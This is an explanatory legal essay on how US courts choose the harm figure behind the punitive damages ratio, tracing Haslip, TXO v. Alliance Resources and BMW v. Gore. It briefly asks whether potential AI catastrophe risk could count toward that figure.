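# Potential harm in punitive damages ratios, from TXO to Campbell, and whether AI catastrophe risk could count

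## How the punitive damages ratio works and why its denominator matters

American courts use the punitive damages ratio to judge whether a punitive award is so large that it violates the Constitution. A court divides the punitive damages by the harm the defendant caused or, in some cases, could have caused. Choosing which harm to use as the denominator is difficult, and the choice can make the same award look outrageous or ordinary.

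A defendant who loses a civil lawsuit normally pays compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's proven loss. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), Justice Kennedy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that these damages redress "the concrete loss that the plaintiff has suffered". This definition comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the American law of civil wrongs. The American Law Institute (2026), the private body that publishes the Restatement, announced in May that its members had approved a new volume on remedies, including the measurement of damages.

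Punitive damages come on top of compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (2010), a legal briefing for Congress, ties them to "particularly egregious conduct". In the trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991), an Alabama judge told the jury that the money goes to the plaintiff but is meant to punish the defendant and to protect the public by deterring the defendant and others from doing the same again. The jurors did not have to award any, but if they did, they had to consider how bad the wrong was and how necessary it was to prevent similar ones.

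Some 65 English enactments between 1275 and 1753 provided for double, treble or quadruple damages, according to scholars cited by Justice Stevens in the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). American juries were making punitive awards by the 1780s, although the idea had critics, including a New Hampshire court that called it "a monstrous heresy" in the 1870s. The traditional method has changed little since the 1780s. The jury picks a sum, then the trial judge and the appeal courts check that it is reasonable.

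For a long time, punitive awards were small enough that few people worried about them. *Calculating Punitive Damages Ratios with Extracompensatory Attorney Fees and Judgment Interest* (Behrens, Silverman and Appel, 2013) dates the change to the late 1960s, when courts began to allow punitive damages for unintentional conduct such as selling a defective product, and describes a dramatic rise in the size of awards over the next two decades. All three authors practise at a law firm that argues for limits on such awards, and the history was already disputed in *Haslip*, where an association of trial lawyers told the justices that there had been no "explosion" of punitive damages.

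### Where the Constitution comes in

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. It applies to lawsuits between private parties because a jury that awards damages under state law exercises state power. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Gore* that the clause bars a state from imposing a "grossly excessive" punishment on someone who has committed a civil wrong.

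The main reason for limiting punitive damages is fair notice. People should be able to learn in advance what conduct the law will punish and how severe the punishment may be. In *State Farm*, Justice Kennedy added that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, but civil defendants lack the protections of a criminal trial.

None of this was settled law before the 1990s. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not apply to punitive damages in suits between private parties, but it left the due process question open. The Court took up that question in *Haslip*. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought judges should not ask whether the procedure for setting these awards was reasonable. Juries had set them at their discretion since before the Fourteenth Amendment existed, and in his view a procedure that long established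 was due process as long as it did not violate the Bill of Rights.

### Haslip and its two ratios

In *Haslip*, an agent named Lemmie Ruffin sold life insurance for Pacific Mutual and health insurance for an unrelated company, Union Fidelity. In 1981 he sold both to Roosevelt City, Alabama, for its employees, and then kept most of the health premiums. Union Fidelity addressed notices that the cover had lapsed to the employees in care of Ruffin and a Pacific Mutual manager, but nobody passed them on. When Cleopatra Haslip, one of the employees, went into hospital in January 1982, the hospital could not confirm that she had insurance and made her pay part of the bill before she left. Her doctor, who had not been paid, used a collection agency, which won a judgment against her and hurt her credit.

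The jury awarded Haslip $1,040,000 as a single sum, without saying how much of it was punitive. The justices estimated the split from her lawyer's request for $3 million in punitive damages and $200,000 in compensation, which included less than $4,000 in out-of-pocket expenses. If the jury granted the compensation in full, the remaining $840,000 was punitive, and the justices accepted that figure as the probable minimum.

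The punitive award was a little over four times the compensatory damages and more than 200 times Haslip's out-of-pocket costs. Writing for the majority, Justice Blackmun made both comparisons, noted that the award far exceeded the fine for insurance fraud, and conceded that these comparisons "may be close to the line". The Court still upheld the award. Blackmun declined to draw a "mathematical bright line" that would fit every case, and he relied heavily on the care with which Alabama's courts reviewed such verdicts.

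The lawyers had already disputed the denominator at oral argument. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, a justice suggested that actual damages were about $210,000, which would make the ratio four to one. Bruce Beckman, for Pacific Mutual, replied that all the plaintiffs together had economic losses of about $3,900 and that the total award was around $1,077,000. Stevens then asked whether, for Haslip herself, the Court could treat the punitive damages as roughly four times the actual damages, and Beckman agreed that it could. Later opinions, including *State Farm*, cite *Haslip* for the idea that four to one may be close to the line, and the figure of 200 no longer appears. That is a generous reading of an opinion that included both numbers, but it is defensible, because compensation for distress and a damaged reputation is compensation for real harm.

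*Haslip* also contains the phrase that gave rise to the idea of counting potential harm. Alabama's judges reviewed punitive awards using a list of factors. The first was whether the award bore a reasonable relationship both to the harm already done and to "the harm likely to result from the defendant's conduct". Blackmun approved the list as a whole. He did not put a figure on the harm likely to result from Ruffin's fraud, and did not need to, because the ratio was four to one. The phrase mattered much more two years later, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993).

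### The three guideposts

Since *Gore*, courts have tested punitive awards against three guideposts. The first is reprehensibility, or how blameworthy the conduct was, which the U.S. Supreme Court has called perhaps the most important. Courts consider whether the harm was physical or only economic, whether the defendant recklessly disregarded other people's safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the defendant acted with malice or deceit. The second is the ratio, which *Gore* describes as the disparity between the punitive award and "the harm or potential harm" to the plaintiff. The third is a comparison with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. This comparison works fairly well for consumer fraud, where a statute usually sets a fine, but Rossini (2022), in *Constitutional Limits of Punitive Damages Awards*, points out that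 it is poorly suited to personal injury and wrongful death claims.

The ratio is one consideration among several, and a court can approve a high one or reject a low one. But it is the only guidepost that produces a number from the case itself, and under *State Farm* few awards with a ratio much above single digits will survive. So lawyers on both sides have good reason to argue about what goes into it.

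### What goes underneath

The ratio is R = P ÷ H, where P is the punitive award and H, the denominator, is the harm the court decides to count. A larger H makes the ratio smaller and the award easier to defend.

Potential harm is only one way to enlarge H. Behrens and colleagues give the example of a jury that awards $50,000 in actual damages and $1 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the judge adds $200,000 of the plaintiff's legal fees to the denominator, the ratio falls to 4 to 1. They also describe a real Oklahoma case with $750,000 in actual damages and $53.6 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 70 to 1. The appeal court added $12.5 million of interest to the denominator, which reduced the ratio to 4 to 1, and upheld the award. They think courts should not count fees or interest, because neither measures the harm done to the plaintiff. Several courts, including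 the highest courts of Utah and the District of Columbia, have refused to count legal fees.

The ratio also depends on whether a court calculates it for the whole judgment or for each defendant. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *The Bert Co. v. Turk*, where several defendants had jointly wronged the plaintiff, the ratio was 11.2 to 1 for the whole judgment, but between 1.81 and 6 to 1 when the judges calculated it separately for each defendant. The court generally endorsed the per-defendant method, reasoning that due process rights belong to each defendant individually.

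A hypothetical case shows how potential harm can affect the ratio. Suppose a contractor knowingly installs a defective boiler in one of ten attached houses in a row. The boiler catches fire, someone puts the fire out with an extinguisher within minutes, and the owner loses $10,000. Had the fire taken hold, it would have destroyed the house, a loss of $500,000. The jury awards the owner $10,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

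The $10,000 is the actual harm, which courts usually measure by the compensatory award. Against that figure, the ratio is 100 to 1, and the punitive award is unlikely to survive review. The $500,000 loss of the house is potential harm, which the contractor's conduct could have caused but did not. Against that figure, the ratio is 2 to 1, half of what the justices tolerated in *Haslip*. The contractor's conduct and the punitive award are the same in both calculations.

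A court that wants to use potential harm must make two more choices, and it could easily make either one without noticing.

One question is whose harm counts. If the fire had taken hold, it would have spread along the whole row, and ten houses at $500,000 each come to $5 million. The argument for counting all ten is that punitive damages are supposed to protect the public, and the neighbours were in as much danger as the owner. But the neighbours are not parties to the lawsuit, and they lost nothing. If the fire had reached them, they could have brought their own claims, each perhaps with a separate punitive award.

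The other choice is whether to reduce the harm figure to reflect its probability. The $500,000 is undiscounted potential harm, meaning the full loss if the feared outcome had occurred, however unlikely it was. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a boiler fire of this sort takes hold one time in ten, the owner's expected harm is 0.1 × $500,000, or $50,000, and the ratio is 20 to 1.

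The two choices are independent of each other, so there are four possible denominators for the same $1 million:

| Whose harm counts | Undiscounted potential harm | Expected harm, at a probability of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's alone | $500,000 (ratio 2 to 1) | $50,000 (ratio 20 to 1) |
| All ten households' | $5 million (ratio 0.2 to 1) | $500,000 (ratio 2 to 1) |

Two of the four cells give a ratio of 2 to 1, but the reasoning behind each is quite different. If a court reports only the final ratio, readers may not know what it counted.

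The gap between the columns widens as the danger becomes less likely. If the fire had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking hold, the undiscounted figure for the owner's house would still be $500,000 and the ratio still 2 to 1. But the expected harm would fall to $500, less than the damage the fire actually did. Adding it to the actual harm would lower the ratio only from 100 to 1 to about 95 to 1.

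Which measure is fairer probably depends on what the defendant intended. A swindler who tries to steal $500,000 and is caught after the first $10,000 meant to take the rest, so it would be odd to reduce the figure because his plan was unlikely to succeed. The contractor did not want the house to burn down, and for him the undiscounted figure seems too blunt, since it treats a one-in-ten danger the same as a one-in-a-thousand danger. Expected harm avoids that problem, but someone has to prove the probability, and the evidence for rare events may be thin. A court can also leave the denominator alone and give weight to the danger under the first guidepost, which already covers reckless disregard for the safety of others.

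When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, could a court count the catastrophe's expected cost in the denominator? But most of that loss would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit, and nobody can state its probability with much confidence.

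## TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993): counting what a failed scheme would have cost

*TXO* arose from a dispute over gas royalties. In 1984, geologists at TXO Production Corp., part of the US Steel group, became interested in the Blevins tract, about a thousand acres of unused land in McDowell County, West Virginia. The Tug Fork Land Company owned the tract and had leased the oil and gas rights to Alliance Resources. Stuart (1994), in *Mean, Stupid Defendants Jarring Our Constitutional Sensibilities*, reports that TXO offered Alliance $20 an acre in cash, 22 percent of the oil and gas revenue, and payment of all the development costs in return for the rights. Alliance thought this a "phenomenal offer" and accepted it. Under the deal, Alliance would have to return the money if TXO's attorney concluded that Alliance's title to the rights was bad.

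TXO's lawyers then raised a doubt about a 1958 deed in which Tug Fork had sold coal under the tract to Leo Signaigo. Tug Fork had kept "all the oil and gas and all the coal" in two named seams. This naturally means that it kept all the oil and gas under the land, plus the coal in those two seams. TXO's lawyers thought the limit to two seams might also apply to the oil and gas, in which case Signaigo had bought the rest of the oil and gas. But Signaigo told TXO that he had bought only coal. The lawyers drafted an affidavit that misstated his view of the deal, and he refused to sign it.

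Next, TXO paid $6,000 for a quitclaim deed from the Virginia Crews Coal Company, which had since acquired Signaigo's interest. A quitclaim deed passes on whatever rights the seller has, without any promise that there are any. TXO entered the deed in the public record before telling Alliance there was a problem, then tried to renegotiate the royalty. When Alliance refused, TXO sued for a ruling on who owned the rights.

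Alliance and Tug Fork countersued for slander of title, an old and rarely used claim against someone who casts false doubt on another's ownership of property. The trial judge found the 1958 deed "clear and unambiguous" and dismissed TXO's claim. The jury awarded $19,000 in actual damages, the amount Alliance had spent on lawyers to fight TXO's lawsuit, and $10 million in punitive damages. Justice O'Connor (1993) pointed out in her dissent that this was 20 times the largest punitive award West Virginia's courts had ever upheld, and ten times the largest that any American court had upheld on appeal for slander of title.

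West Virginia's highest court, the Supreme Court of Appeals, upheld the award. In its opinion (available on Leagle), the court found that TXO knowingly brought a frivolous lawsuit and that its real aim was to reduce the royalty. The judges thought that if TXO had honestly been worried about title, it could easily have asked Alliance to clear up the doubt or assigned the quitclaim deed to Tug Fork.

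Justice Neely, who wrote the opinion, also sorted defendants in punitive damages cases into the "really stupid" and the "really mean". He set an outer limit of roughly 5 to 1 in ordinary cases for stupid defendants, who do harm through extreme carelessness. Even 500 to 1 was not automatically unconstitutional for mean defendants, who do harm on purpose. A further category covered "really stupid defendants who could have caused a great deal of harm" but caused very little. A careless near miss that did limited harm would belong there. The court put TXO among the mean. Stuart thought the labels added nothing, since it would be hard to deny that TXO was both.

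### Harm to the intended victim

TXO took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the award six to three in June 1993, though the six justices did not agree on why. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, the lead opinion of the winning side when no opinion has a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Blackmun joined him in finding that the size of the award did not violate due process.

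Stevens adopted neither side's proposed test. Alliance wanted the Court to uphold any award that had a rational basis, a standard almost any award would meet. TXO wanted closer scrutiny, including comparisons with other awards and with statutory penalties. Stevens repeated from *Haslip* that no mathematical line would fit every case and asked whether the award was reasonable given the facts of the case.

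Stevens conceded that there was a "dramatic disparity" between $19,000 and $10 million but did not think it controlling "in a case of this character". The jury could reasonably have found that TXO set out, through malice and fraud, to win back some or all of the royalties it had promised. He therefore compared the award with the harm TXO would have done "to its intended victim if the wrongful plan had succeeded" (quoted in Stuart). For support, he cited the phrase in *Haslip* about harm likely to result. He also gave weight to the harm such conduct could do to other victims, which the state court had put at millions of dollars.

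Stevens borrowed an example from *Garnes v. Fleming Landfill*, a 1991 West Virginia decision, to show why small damages need not mean a small punishment. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd. By luck he hits nobody, and the only damage is to a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could find only $10 in compensatory damages and still award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to discourage such behaviour. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, an article from a law firm that represents plaintiffs, quotes the passage.

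If "thousands" means $5,000, the ratio is 500 to 1, which is close to TXO's own, and few people would think $5,000 too harsh for shooting into a crowd. But a court that divided by the potential harm would have to put a value on one or more deaths. If it chose $5 million, a punitive award of $5,000 would be a thousandth of that harm, and a ratio of 1 to 1 would allow an award a thousand times larger. The example is a good reason not to let trivial damage protect a very dangerous act from serious punishment, but it gives no method for working out how much punishment a particular danger justifies.

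The shooting example also differs from TXO's conduct in two ways that matter later. First, the gunman is reckless, and nothing in the example suggests that he wanted to kill anyone, whereas TXO had a plan and knew whose royalties it was after. Second, most of the people he endangered are not in the lawsuit. Only the owner of the glasses has a claim for property damage, but the shooting is so serious because it endangered everyone in the crowd. In *TXO*, Stevens could count a loss that would have fallen on the plaintiffs themselves, Alliance and Tug Fork. Fourteen years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties.

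Stevens weighed potential harm together with TXO's bad faith, its record of similar schemes in other parts of the country, and its wealth, and concluded that the award was large but within the state's power. This reasoning leaves unclear whether potential harm alone would have been enough.

### What the royalties were worth

Alliance and Tug Fork told the justices that TXO's scheme would have cost them between $5 million and $8.3 million. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the lower figure assumed 15 gas wells and the higher one 25. Both figures imply about $333,000 in lost royalties per well. At a 22 percent royalty, each well would have had to bring in about $1.5 million.

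Justice Kennedy did not believe the higher figure. It depended on all 25 wells succeeding and on TXO recovering as much gas as possible from each. It was also not discounted, although money due in twenty years is worth less than money today. Laurence Tribe, who argued for Alliance and Tug Fork, replied that his side had used the 1985 gas price throughout, while TXO's own experts expected the price to rise four- or fivefold over the wells' 20-year life. That is a rise of 7 or 8 percent a year, which would cancel a discount rate of about the same size. Tribe's reply deals reasonably well with the timing of the payments but not with the risk of dry or disappointing wells, and he said himself that one well had already disappointed. Kennedy added that people punished for overzealousness might find it odd to see "some puffing in the figures" used to justify the punishment.

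Tribe also mentioned that his side's brief in the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals had put what TXO hoped to gain at $13,676,252. Kennedy pointed out that this was gross production revenue and that the case was about lost royalties. Tribe agreed and started to say what 22 percent of that revenue would be, but the questioning moved on before he gave the figure, which is about $3 million.

Stevens did not rely on the $5 million to $8.3 million estimate either. O'Connor wrote that the plurality refused to use it and instead offered "a series of its own estimates" without explaining where they came from. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters, with three round numbers below the plaintiffs' range.

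| Harm counted | Amount | Ratio for a $10 million award |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | $19,000 | 526 to 1 |
| Plaintiffs' estimate, 25 wells | $8.3 million | 1.2 to 1 |
| Plaintiffs' estimate, 15 wells | $5 million | 2 to 1 |
| Potential harm of $4 million | $4 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| 22 percent of the revenue figure in the state court brief | $3 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| Potential harm of $2 million | $2 million | 5 to 1 |
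| Potential harm of $1 million | $1 million | 10 to 1 |

Once a court accepts that millions were at stake, the exact estimate affects the ratio much less than the decision to count potential harm at all. Lowering the harm figure from $8.3 million to $1 million multiplies the ratio by about eight, while lowering it from $1 million to the $19,000 in actual damages multiplies it by more than fifty. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Court later read *TXO* as involving a ratio to potential harm of not more than 10 to 1, which matches the bottom row.

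All these figures for potential harm assume that TXO would have taken the whole royalty, but the jury could have believed that TXO wanted only part of it. If TXO had aimed to halve the royalty, the plaintiffs' range would fall to between $2.5 million and $4.15 million, and the ratio would rise to between 2.4 and 4 to 1, still no higher than in *Haslip*.

They are also not discounted for the chance that the scheme would fail. TXO was relying on a deed that the trial judge thought clearly gave it nothing, so it presumably had a poor chance of winning in court. If its chance of taking $5 million in royalties was one in ten, the expected harm was $500,000 and the ratio was 20 to 1. But TXO could have gained without winning in court, since a tired or frightened opponent might have settled for a lower royalty, and it is hard to say how likely that was. The undiscounted figure still seems fair here,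 because TXO meant to take the whole sum, like the swindler caught after his first $10,000.

### What TXO's lawyer conceded

Carter Phillips, arguing for TXO, was at first reluctant to accept that harm that never happened could count toward punitive damages. One justice asked whether a state with a clear rule in advance could base punitive damages on the economic harm a defendant had intended or threatened. Phillips said the question was hard to answer in the abstract and that such a rule might still produce excessive awards.

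He worried about over-deterrence, arguing that to stop this kind of conduct, a court needs to take away only the defendant's actual profit, plus some multiple of it for the times when nobody finds out. But a failed scheme earns no profit, so this formula gives zero. Tribe answered that West Virginia and several other states punish wrongdoers according to what they "hoped and intended to gain", regardless of what they actually gained.

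A few minutes later, Phillips conceded the principle. A justice asked whether he really disputed that expected harm, "even though not realized", could be the baseline for an award, or whether the only issue was the sufficiency of the evidence. "Exactly, Your Honor," Phillips said, and he agreed that the evidence was the issue. He later took back some of this, calling the method "grossly over-deterring" and seeing no reason to assume that West Virginia would adopt it. But he also said that if the justices set the verdict aside, a new jury could properly consider how much harm the scheme would have done to Alliance. He expected that figure to be nowhere near $5 million.

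Tribe's main argument for counting potential harm was about incentives. The $19,000, he said, was only the cost of hiring lawyers to stop TXO and had nothing to do with what TXO stood to gain. If courts allowed only a low multiple of that sum, they would reward the wrongdoer whenever the victim was tough enough to fight back early.

Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company can gain $5 million from a scheme like TXO's, and that each time the scheme fails, the company pays $19,000 in compensation and four times as much in punitive damages, or $95,000 in all. Ignoring its own legal bills, the company comes out ahead on average if the scheme works more than about one time in 50. With punitive damages of $10 million, the scheme has to work about two times in three for the company to break even. This optimistically assumes that every failure ends in a judgment against the company.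 If some victims never sue, punitive damages have to be larger still to deter the scheme.

In this case potential harm and potential gain were equal, because every dollar that Alliance lost in royalties would have gone to TXO. Tribe said this and added that TXO had agreed in its own brief. The two amounts usually match in fraud and theft, but not in dangerous conduct. The contractor with the defective boiler might have saved a few hundred dollars by putting a $500,000 house at risk. An award based on the harm he risked would be far larger than one based on what he hoped to save, and Tribe's incentive argument about stolen royalties does not by itself settle which measure a court should use.

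The justices also asked Phillips about people outside the lawsuit. He said that West Virginia could not punish TXO for potential injury to people in other states, who could sue there, but he accepted that a company's conduct elsewhere could show malice and the need for a stronger deterrent. One justice asked whether, if a defendant had tried ten times to gain $5 million each time, the jury could consider the total of $50 million. A $10 million award would be a fifth of that amount. Phillips thought the jury probably could consider the total, though he denied that his client's record came close to justifying the award.

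### O'Connor's objections

O'Connor accepted the idea of potential harm but thought the plurality should not have used it in this case. She had "no quarrel" with the view that "in the abstract" a court may base punitive damages on harm the victim escaped or on the gain the defendant expected. She wrote that this practice served the state's interests in deterrence and retribution and was very old.

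Her example was *Benson v. Frederick*, an English case from 1766. The defendant had ordered two drummers to flog the plaintiff, but they went easy on him. The court let the damages stand although they were out of proportion to the plaintiff's suffering, because the drummers, not the defendant, deserved the credit for how little he suffered. The case fits *TXO* fairly well. TXO had done what it could to get the royalties, and its plan failed because Signaigo would not sign a false affidavit and Alliance would not back down. But in *Benson*, too, the defendant wanted the greater harm to happen, so the case offers less support for charging someone with a disaster that he risked but hoped to avoid.

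O'Connor objected that the $5 million to $8.3 million estimate "appears nowhere in the record". No expert or ordinary witness had given the jury any such figure. The plaintiffs' lawyers later built the estimate from technical documents and scattered testimony, but nobody had pointed the jury to that material or explained how to combine the numbers.

At oral argument, she had pressed Tribe on this. He conceded that nobody had given the jury the total, but said the jury could have multiplied it out from his side's evidence on how many wells TXO could drill, how much gas each would produce and what the gas would sell for. He also said that TXO's witnesses had admitted under cross-examination that the company expected a multimillion-dollar income, and that TXO never offered competing figures.

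Phillips offered an explanation for TXO's silence. He said the plaintiffs had introduced the evidence to support a different complaint, that TXO had capped a well in bad faith and so deprived them of income, and had dropped that complaint in the middle of the trial. If he was right, TXO then had little reason to dispute the gas figures, because nobody was asking the jury to base anything on them. Tribe answered that TXO could have asked for a separate hearing on punitive damages, or for written questions that would have made the jury explain its number. Instead, TXO chose to insist on its innocence and keep the jury's mind off punishment. That is a fair criticism of TXO's tactics, but the estimate was still not evidence, because the jury never heard it.

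The judge's instructions further weakened the plurality's position. He told the jurors to consider the nature of the wrongdoing, "the extent of the harm inflicted", the defendant's intent and wealth, and any mitigating circumstances, but did not mention harm that TXO might have inflicted. Tribe argued that the word "intent" and the instruction to deter TXO from "like offenses" pointed the jury towards what the company had hoped to gain. During Phillips's rebuttal, one justice similarly suggested that deterring people means outweighing the temptation, though he admitted that this might assume more analytical skill than a jury has. O'Connor replied in her dissent that the judge had tied deterrence to the defendant's wealth, telling the jurors that it might take a larger fine to deter a rich defendant than one of ordinary means. In her view, no reasonable juror who heard this would have felt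 free to use potential harm.

The two sides' readings differ most over the closing speeches to the jury. Tribe quoted a line that called the lease a huge money-maker, worth the scheme, and urged a punishment to fit. The plurality relied on the same part of the speech, but O'Connor read on a little further. Counsel for Alliance had said that the punishment should fit the scheme and also "fit the wealth", then asked, "Now, how much is the wealth?" He went on to describe a company worth $2 billion with average earnings of $225 million and never put a figure on the potential profit. Tug Fork's lawyer did mention that TXO expected the wells to make a lot of money, but he was explaining its motive. When he reached punitive damages, he suggested that a million or twelve million dollars would not be out of line for a corporation with assets of about a billion. The jury awarded $10 million, which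 is 1 percent of a billion. Corporate wealth explains that number much more convincingly than lost royalties do.

O'Connor also objected that the estimate came too late. It first appeared after the justices had agreed to hear the case, and the plaintiffs had not used it to defend the verdict in West Virginia. She seems to have been right about the estimate itself, but the $13.7 million revenue figure in the state court brief shows that the plaintiffs' lawyers had considered the scheme's value before the case reached the Supreme Court.

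O'Connor found only one reference to potential harm in the state court's opinion, a remark about the "millions of dollars of damages" that TXO might cause to "other victims" if it did the same thing again. The remark does not concern what Alliance stood to lose. She also observed that almost any civil wrong could cause millions of dollars of harm if a defendant repeated it against enough people. Tribe had tried to read the remark as covering his clients too, since the lost royalties would have been theirs. Stuart also describes the state judges as reasoning that TXO could have cost Alliance millions. But the words O'Connor quotes favour her reading.

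All this mattered to O'Connor because she thought due process requires a jury to have reached its result for permissible reasons. Stevens thought it was enough that the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to see millions of dollars at stake. In her view, an appeal court that supplies a good reason afterwards may be covering up a bad one. She suspected that the jurors had punished TXO for being large, rich and from out of state. Tribe called this a red herring, since Alliance was also a Texas corporation. O'Connor described the plaintiffs as "primarily local", so both could be right.

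The plurality had only a partial answer. It gave up the plaintiffs' estimate and relied on the closing arguments and the gas evidence to show that the jury could have thought the royalties were worth a great deal. It did not decide whether the jury instructions were constitutional, because TXO had not properly raised the issue in the West Virginia courts. This weakens *TXO* as a model for later cases, because Stevens showed that potential harm could justify a $10 million award but not that the jury had based this award on it.

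### Whether TXO had fair warning

TXO also complained that when it recorded the quitclaim deed, nothing in West Virginia law had warned it that a jury could award so much or rely on potential harm. This was a serious objection because the constitutional limits on punitive damages rest mainly on fair notice.

At the oral argument, a justice objected that, under this argument, no state could ever develop a law of punitive damages, because the first defendant to pay them could always say that he had no warning. Phillips accepted that a state could adopt punitive damages for the first time in a case of intentional wrongdoing. He then argued more narrowly that it was unfair to defend a verdict with a theory the jury had never considered.

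Kennedy joined Stevens, Rehnquist and Blackmun in rejecting TXO's notice argument. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the 1982 case *Wells v. Smith*, in which West Virginia's highest court held that a defendant could owe punitive damages even if the jury awarded no compensation. TXO therefore had reason to know, before it dealt with Alliance, that the state's courts did not tie punitive damages closely to proven loss.

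That is adequate warning that the ratio might be very high, but it is less clear whether it is adequate warning of which harm a court will count. When Tribe cited *Wells* at the argument, he admitted that it did not define the denominator, and a justice replied that it would be very difficult to put anyone on notice without discussing that. The omission hardly mattered for TXO, because a company that tries to take several million dollars in royalties knows roughly how much it is trying to take. A defendant who was merely careless, though, may have no idea how much harm he has risked.

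### How the justices divided

Kennedy, who had sharply questioned the plaintiffs' estimate at oral argument, voted to uphold the award without relying on it. He thought "reasonableness" was not a standard, because it gave judges no way to compare the punishment with the wrong. He asked instead why the jury had awarded the money. An award motivated by bias or passion was unconstitutional whatever its size, but one that reflected a rational concern for punishment and deterrence could stand. The evidence of TXO's deliberate wrongdoing persuaded him that the jury's motive had probably been legitimate.

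Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, kept to the view he had taken in *Haslip*. He thought the Constitution guaranteed TXO the traditional procedure, including a judge's review of whether the award was reasonable, but not that the judge would get the answer right. The two justices therefore did not need to decide what harm should count.

Justice White joined all of O'Connor's dissent. Justice Souter joined only parts of it, including the argument that the jury instructions ruled out potential harm and the discussion of bias against TXO. He did not join the passage that accepts potential harm in principle.

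| Justices | The $10 million award | Potential harm to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens, Rehnquist, Blackmun | Uphold | Accepted it and relied on it |
| Kennedy | Uphold | Relied on the jury's motives instead |
| Scalia, Thomas | Uphold | Saw no constitutional right to a reasonable amount |
| O'Connor, White | Strike down | Accepted it in the abstract but rejected it on this record |
| Souter | Strike down | Joined the argument that the instructions excluded it, but not the acceptance in principle |

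Five justices therefore agreed that a court may count harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but two of them dissented, so their views were not binding. Only three thought that potential harm helped to justify the jury's award against TXO. Stuart, writing the following year, expected lower courts to struggle with the decision and thought it had undone *Haslip*'s promising start towards firmer limits.

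## BMW v. Gore (1996): harm "likely to result"

In January 1990, Dr. Ira Gore bought a black BMW sports sedan for $40,750.88 from a dealer in Birmingham, Alabama. He drove it for about nine months without noticing a problem, then took it to a shop called Slick Finish to improve its appearance. The shop's owner saw signs that the car had been repainted. BMW's American distributor had repainted it for $601.37 and sold it as new. Both sides in the lawsuit presumed that acid rain had damaged the original finish on the way from Germany. Under a national policy dating from 1983, the distributor told dealers about a repair only if it cost more than 3 percent of the car's suggested price, and this one cost about 1.5 percent.

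Gore sued for fraud. A former BMW dealer testified that a repainted car was worth about 10 percent less than an undamaged one, and the jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensatory damages. Gore also showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new since 1983, 14 of them in Alabama. His lawyer suggested multiplying $4,000 by roughly a thousand cars, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages.

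The Alabama Supreme Court held that the jury should not have counted sales in other states and halved the award to $2 million. The court said it based this figure on similar cases about cars, but the only one it cited was *Yates v. BMW*, in which another Alabama buyer had won a verdict over the same policy but received no punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote that the jury's method, limited to Alabama sales, would have produced $56,000.

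In May 1996, the justices struck down the $2 million award by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that BMW's conduct was not especially reprehensible, that the award was 500 times Gore's loss, and that Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000. Justice Scalia noted in dissent that the Court had never before overturned a state punitive award only because it was unreasonably large.

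### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "harm likely to result" comes from a list of factors in *Green Oil Co. v. Hornsby* (1989), where the Alabama Supreme Court required a punitive award to be reasonably related both to the harm already done and to "the harm that is likely to occur from the defendant's conduct". Justice Blackmun changed "likely to occur" to "likely to result" when he summarised Alabama's rules for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Haslip*, but the meaning is nearly the same. Justice Breyer quoted the original wording in his concurring opinion in *Gore*.

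Alabama's judges could consider seven factors in deciding whether an award was "excessive or inadequate". One was the award's relationship to harm, which they did not have to calculate as a ratio. Others included the defendant's profit, its financial position and the costs of the lawsuit.

In *TXO*, Stevens relied on *Haslip*'s phrase "likely to result" to justify counting royalties that the plaintiffs had never lost. But in a passage that Shernoff reproduces, he wrote of "the potential harm that might result" from the defendant's conduct, which is a much looser test. A harm with one chance in a hundred might result, but few people would call it likely. Stevens wrote that counting potential harm was consistent with *Haslip* and did not discuss the change of wording.

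Three years later, in *Gore*, Justice Stevens returned to the original phrase. He wrote that *TXO*, "following dicta in *Haslip*", had confirmed that "the proper inquiry" was whether the punitive award bore a reasonable relationship to "the harm likely to result from the defendant's conduct" as well as the harm that had occurred. Dicta are remarks that a court did not need to make to decide the case, and they do not bind later courts. The label fits the phrase in *Haslip*, because the award there was only about four times the compensatory damages. *Gore* nevertheless made what had been an optional factor on one state's list the constitutional test nationwide.

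### How TXO became a 10 to 1 case

Stevens needed the phrase "likely to result" to explain why the Court would uphold the award in *TXO* but strike down the one in *Gore*. Measured by actual harm, the ratios were similar, at 526 to 1 in *TXO* and 500 to 1 in *Gore*. Scalia had predicted in *TXO* that courts might answer any future challenge by observing that "this is no worse than *TXO*", and Stevens suggested in a footnote that the Alabama court might have chosen 500 to 1 for that reason.

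He answered that the two cases had different denominators. In upholding the *TXO* award, he wrote, the Court had looked to the harm that "would have ensued if the tortious plan had succeeded", which suggested that "the relevant ratio was not more than 10 to 1". The award against BMW was therefore "dramatically greater" in proportion than the awards in *Haslip* and *TXO*. On these figures, the BMW ratio was 50 times as high as the *TXO* ratio.

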